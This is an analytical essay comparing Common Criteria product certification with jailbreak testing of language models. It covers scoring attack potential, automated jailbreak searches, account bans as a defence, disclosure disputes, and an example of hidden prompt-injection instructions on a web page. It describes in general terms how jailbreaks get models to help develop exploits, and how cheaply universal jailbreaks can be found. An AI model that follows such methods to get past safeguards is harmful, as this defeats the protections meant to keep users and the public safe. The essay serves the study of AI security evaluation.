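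The Common Criteria let evaluators take different steps in a focused analysis, as long as they reach the same conclusion about the product. Language model testers have trouble meeting even this requirement because they disagree about what counts as a success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six automated scorers on two sets of human-labelled replies and attributes much of the difficulty of comparing studies to their different definitions of a successful jailbreak. Agreeing on a scorer would help, but two teams would still need enough attempts to tell a real difference from chance.

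Secrecy also prevents other testers from repeating attacks they are not allowed to see. MLCommons withholds details that could help attackers but allows controlled independent review. Similarly, under the Common Criteria, the certifier reads the full test report but the public does not.

### Testers and known weaknesses

The government institutes are independent of the developers they test, but no certifier checks their work or issues a verdict based on it. Private firms are less independent. The four that attacked Astra found no jailbreak severe enough to meet OpenAI's own criteria, and they have long-standing relationships with OpenAI. Familiarity with the safeguards makes them better attackers, but repeat business gives them a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and considers alternatives to having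 the audited company pay, a problem the Common Criteria have not solved either.

The two practices differ most in what happens after testers find a weakness. Astra refused 91.5% of one set of stored cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a large improvement on average. In a Common Criteria evaluation, however, the product would fail if even one of the remaining 8.5% also got past its filters and was within the assumed attacker's means.

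OpenAI does not use such a rule. It thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model based on deep learning, and relies on making them slow to find and on backing up the model's refusals with monitoring and account bans. Its automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI added mitigations and kept testing. It then made its own judgement that the safeguards were sufficient for release, which may be reasonable.

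Outsiders who report a jailbreak have little influence over what follows. Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen but dispute the severity, set their own timetables for repairs and do not guarantee any action. FAR.AI sells no certificates but does test models for developers, so Gleave has unusually good contacts among them. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common severity rating. To match the Common Criteria, the industry would also have to agree on which rating stops a release, and let somebody other than the developer assign the rating.

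### Scoring jailbreaks by attack potential

These ratings illustrate how the attack potential table could be applied to jailbreaks. No laboratory assigned them, and the general table was not designed for language models. Each row assumes public knowledge, unlimited access and standard equipment, each of which scores 0.

| Illustrative attack | Time | Expertise | Total | Levels the target can still meet |
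|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert needs up to a month | 4 | 6 | 10 | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
| An expert needs more than six months | 19 | 6 | 25 (beyond High) | All five |
| UK AISI's experts need about 10 minutes | 0 | 6 | 6 | None |
| UK AISI's experts need just over seven hours | 0 | 6 | 6 | None |

The last two rows use the institute's published times for two models released six months apart. The 40-fold improvement between them adds no points, because the table gives none for times of up to a day. The same is true of the differences between companies that the institute's Xander Davies describes in *State of Jailbreaks*, where some models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. The table therefore misses progress that developers have clearly made. Still, a safeguard that an expert can defeat in a few hours would be a poor candidate for a certificate.

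The score depends heavily on details that the published times leave out. The Star reports that the institute's team used its own algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to one system. Under the Common Criteria method, an extensive attack program counts as specialised equipment, which adds 4 points. If the seven-hour attack needed such a program, its total would be 10 instead of 6 and the target could meet AVA_VAN.1 and 2. If the attack instead needed the developer's confidential policies, they might count as sensitive knowledge and bring the total to 13.

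A low score also matters only if the laboratory finds the attack. Evaluators at AVA_VAN.1 search public sources, so they would probably find the technique behind the 10-minute jailbreak, which was already public. They could easily miss the seven-hour jailbreak and pass the target.

### What the attack potential table handles badly

**Published attacks.** If an expert spends seven months developing a jailbreak, the attack scores 25 under Common Criteria. Once the expert posts it online, a layman can paste it into a chat window, and the score falls to 0. Publication also lowers the scores of attacks on ordinary products, but a jailbreak may be only text, so using a published one often takes no further work. Anthropic's draft severity scale scores discoverability separately, which shows why the rating changed. A public technique gets the full discoverability score, and one that takes months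 of specialist work gets 0. Neither system accounts for the developer's ability to block a published jailbreak for every customer of a hosted model at once.

Using more GPUs can lower an attack's Common Criteria score by reducing the time it takes. One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computing that Astra itself needed. If an expert needed the same amount for one attack, it would take almost 23 years on a single GPU and score a total of 25, which is beyond High. On 1,000 GPUs, it would take just over eight days and score 2 for time, 6 for expertise and 4 for specialised equipment. The total would be 12, which is Enhanced-Basic. An evaluator who considered the cluster expensive enough to count as bespoke equipment would give the attack 15, which is Moderate.

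Under the method, equipment and expertise can replace time, and evaluators should use the less expensive combination. But the method has no factor for money. If an attacker spreads the same computation over more machines, the time needed falls, while the money needed changes much less. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* proposes a table for deep learning that would at least take account of GPU time and the number of queries.

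Computing power can also replace expertise. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of jailbreak techniques on Grok 4.5 and found 63 that were universal, which they define as succeeding more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. When experts guided the choice, 385 of 500 combinations were universal. Experts were far more efficient, but someone without their skill could still run the random search for about $58 if someone else had built the toolkit.

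An evaluator scoring access to a hosted model might count accounts instead of copies of the product. If an expert's one-day jailbreak used up 150 accounts because the developer kept banning them, access would be rated "difficult", which adds 10 points. The total would rise from 6 to 16, enough for the target to meet AVA_VAN.3.

The developer deserves some credit for those bans, but perhaps not that much. Accounts may be cheap, and an attacker can practise on a replica before trying the real system, as GPT-Red did with the vending machine. The rating would also depend on monitoring that the developer can relax after the evaluation. In a similar case, the general method lets evaluators rule out an attack if regular patrols would catch the intruder, but not if the intruder can reach the product over a network.

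The basic Common Criteria score for an attack does not account for luck, although evaluators may use an unlikely chance event to justify a different rating. Luck plays a part in almost every attack on a language model, so evaluators would need a rule for a jailbreak that works once in 2,000 attempts. The general evaluation method does not contain such a rule.

### How deep an evaluation can go

At AVA_VAN.4 and 5, evaluators must examine all the design evidence according to a plan. Some argue that this is impossible for language models, because a neural network has no design of the required kind. An ordinary product's design specifies what each module should do, so an evaluator can consider how each could fail. A developer can describe a model's layers and training in detail, but this doesn't explain why the model refuses one request and answers another.

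Patel (2026), in *SoK: Failure Modes in Common Criteria Product Evaluation*, describes a difficulty in applying Common Criteria evaluation to learned functions. A laboratory can check a product's permitted encryption methods one at a time, but a learned function has no such list to check, and it is unclear what a security requirement for a classifier should state. The RAND study by Alhajjar and colleagues supports this concern, since it traces most weaknesses of generative AI to statistical learning, where reading the code would not reveal them.

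The same study also provides the best argument for the other side. Alhajjar and colleagues identified their 31 classes of vulnerability by breaking AI systems down into components, from the training data to the interfaces. They rate training data as the greatest overall risk and treat retrieval and the context window (the text a model can read at once) as major points of exposure. Evaluators don't need to understand the model's weights to establish who can write to each of these.

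Much of the Common Criteria's list of generic weaknesses also applies to the surrounding software. One item is a delay between checking something and using it. If the recruiter's system checks a candidate's web page for hidden instructions, then downloads the page again to score it, the candidate could change the page in between. An evaluator can find this flaw in the code without sending the model a prompt.

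Access to the weights also helps, because evaluators can use gradients and internal activity to guide the search for attacks. But they cannot examine the weights part by part to work out what each part might do wrong, which is roughly what a methodical analysis of source code involves.

Common Criteria laboratories check that a product implements an encryption algorithm correctly, but their vulnerability analysis does not cover weaknesses in the algorithm itself. A scheme for language model systems could likewise exclude the model and evaluate everything around it. Excluding the model would be harder to justify, though, because cryptographers attack the same public algorithm for years before most products use it, while developers replace models within months and often keep the weights secret.

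A deep evaluation therefore seems attainable for a system whose security does not depend on the model's decisions. For a system that relies on the model's refusals, the upper AVA_VAN levels cannot currently be reached, and the depth of testing may not be the main obstacle. The attacks that UK AISI timed fall in or near the lowest band, so a more thorough laboratory would mostly find additional grounds for failing those targets. Newer models may do better. The four firms found no qualifying jailbreak in Astra, which is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't report how many hours they spent.

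### Failures in Common Criteria evaluations

Common Criteria certificates can also guarantee less than buyers think. In an October 2026 study, Patel sorts the recurring failures of evaluations into nine classes, drawing on public records and on work as an evaluator at one US laboratory between 2019 and 2021. The study does not estimate how often each failure occurs. According to Patel, evaluations take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a language model developer would want to know how much assurance they give.

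Some failures begin with the developer's claim. The developer can define the evaluation's scope so narrowly that it excludes the features customers use most, or can assign a security function, such as user login, to the product's environment, where the laboratory only assumes that it works. The claim can also be wrong, as when a security target lists twelve encryption options but the product offers nine. Such errors often occur because somebody copied the document from an earlier version.

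Other limitations come from the testing. Evaluators test some functions less because they are hard to reach in the product, and the certificate does not show this. Evaluators also test requirements one at a time, so they can miss failures that occur only when requirements are combined. AutoPI has the same limitation when it tries injection techniques one at a time.

Evaluators also find it hard to prove that a product rejected something for the right reason. If the product rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the recording shows only that the connection closed. Language model testers have a similar problem when a jailbreak fails, because a filter may have recognised it or the model may have happened to refuse that time. The outside firms that tested Astra could see which stage had blocked an attempt, so they had better evidence on this point than many laboratories do.

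The vulnerability analysis is often shallower than buyers imagine. In the US scheme, evaluations against protection profiles usually assume an attacker with only Basic attack potential. Deeper analysis can also miss serious flaws. Researchers found ROCA, a flaw that let attackers work out secret keys, in chips certified at high assurance levels. Others defeated a certified PIN entry device by making a hole in its case and attaching a paperclip to a data line inside. Patel, following earlier critics, points out that the developer chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory little commercial reason to look harder. Patel has less first-hand knowledge of vulnerability analysis than of other parts of an evaluation, but the published cases are enough to support the criticism.

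Patel considers seven of the nine classes preventable by the developer. The other two, limited vulnerability analysis and change after certification, come from the scheme itself. A certificate covers one version in one configuration. When the developer releases a security patch, customers must either install it and leave the certified version or keep running code with a known flaw. Certificates can be extended to minor updates, but the procedures take longer than attackers need to exploit a flaw. Configurations also change over time, for example when an administrator enables an old encryption method for one customer and never turns it off.

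These problems are worse for online services. A developer that releases software every week will have replaced the evaluated version long before the certificate arrives, and customers of a hosted service cannot stay on the old one. OpenAI published Astra's system card on September 3, 2026, and by September 29 had added an appendix about dots, a new line of always-on agents that run on the model. An evaluation of the product at launch would not have covered these agents.

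Language model testers handle change better than Common Criteria evaluators do. OpenAI reruns known jailbreaks as regression tests and keeps a team ready to respond to new ones, so its evidence can be days old instead of years old. But nobody outside OpenAI has to agree that the new evidence is good enough.

Patel describes two ways to adapt certification, though no scheme can use either yet. A laboratory could certify the process that produces new versions and spot-check some of them. That would require showing that the process reliably produces safe models, which is much harder than showing that one version resisted attack. Alternatively, the laboratory could certify a small, stable core and accept that the rest will change. This would suit a language model system with a mediator, because the developer could replace the model without changing the code that limits its actions.

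Patel's most practical suggestion is a command that shows administrators whether a product is still in its certified configuration. A similar command could show a hosted model's version and active filters. But developers might hesitate to disclose everything, because an attacker whose account had been moved to stricter limits could see the change and open another account.
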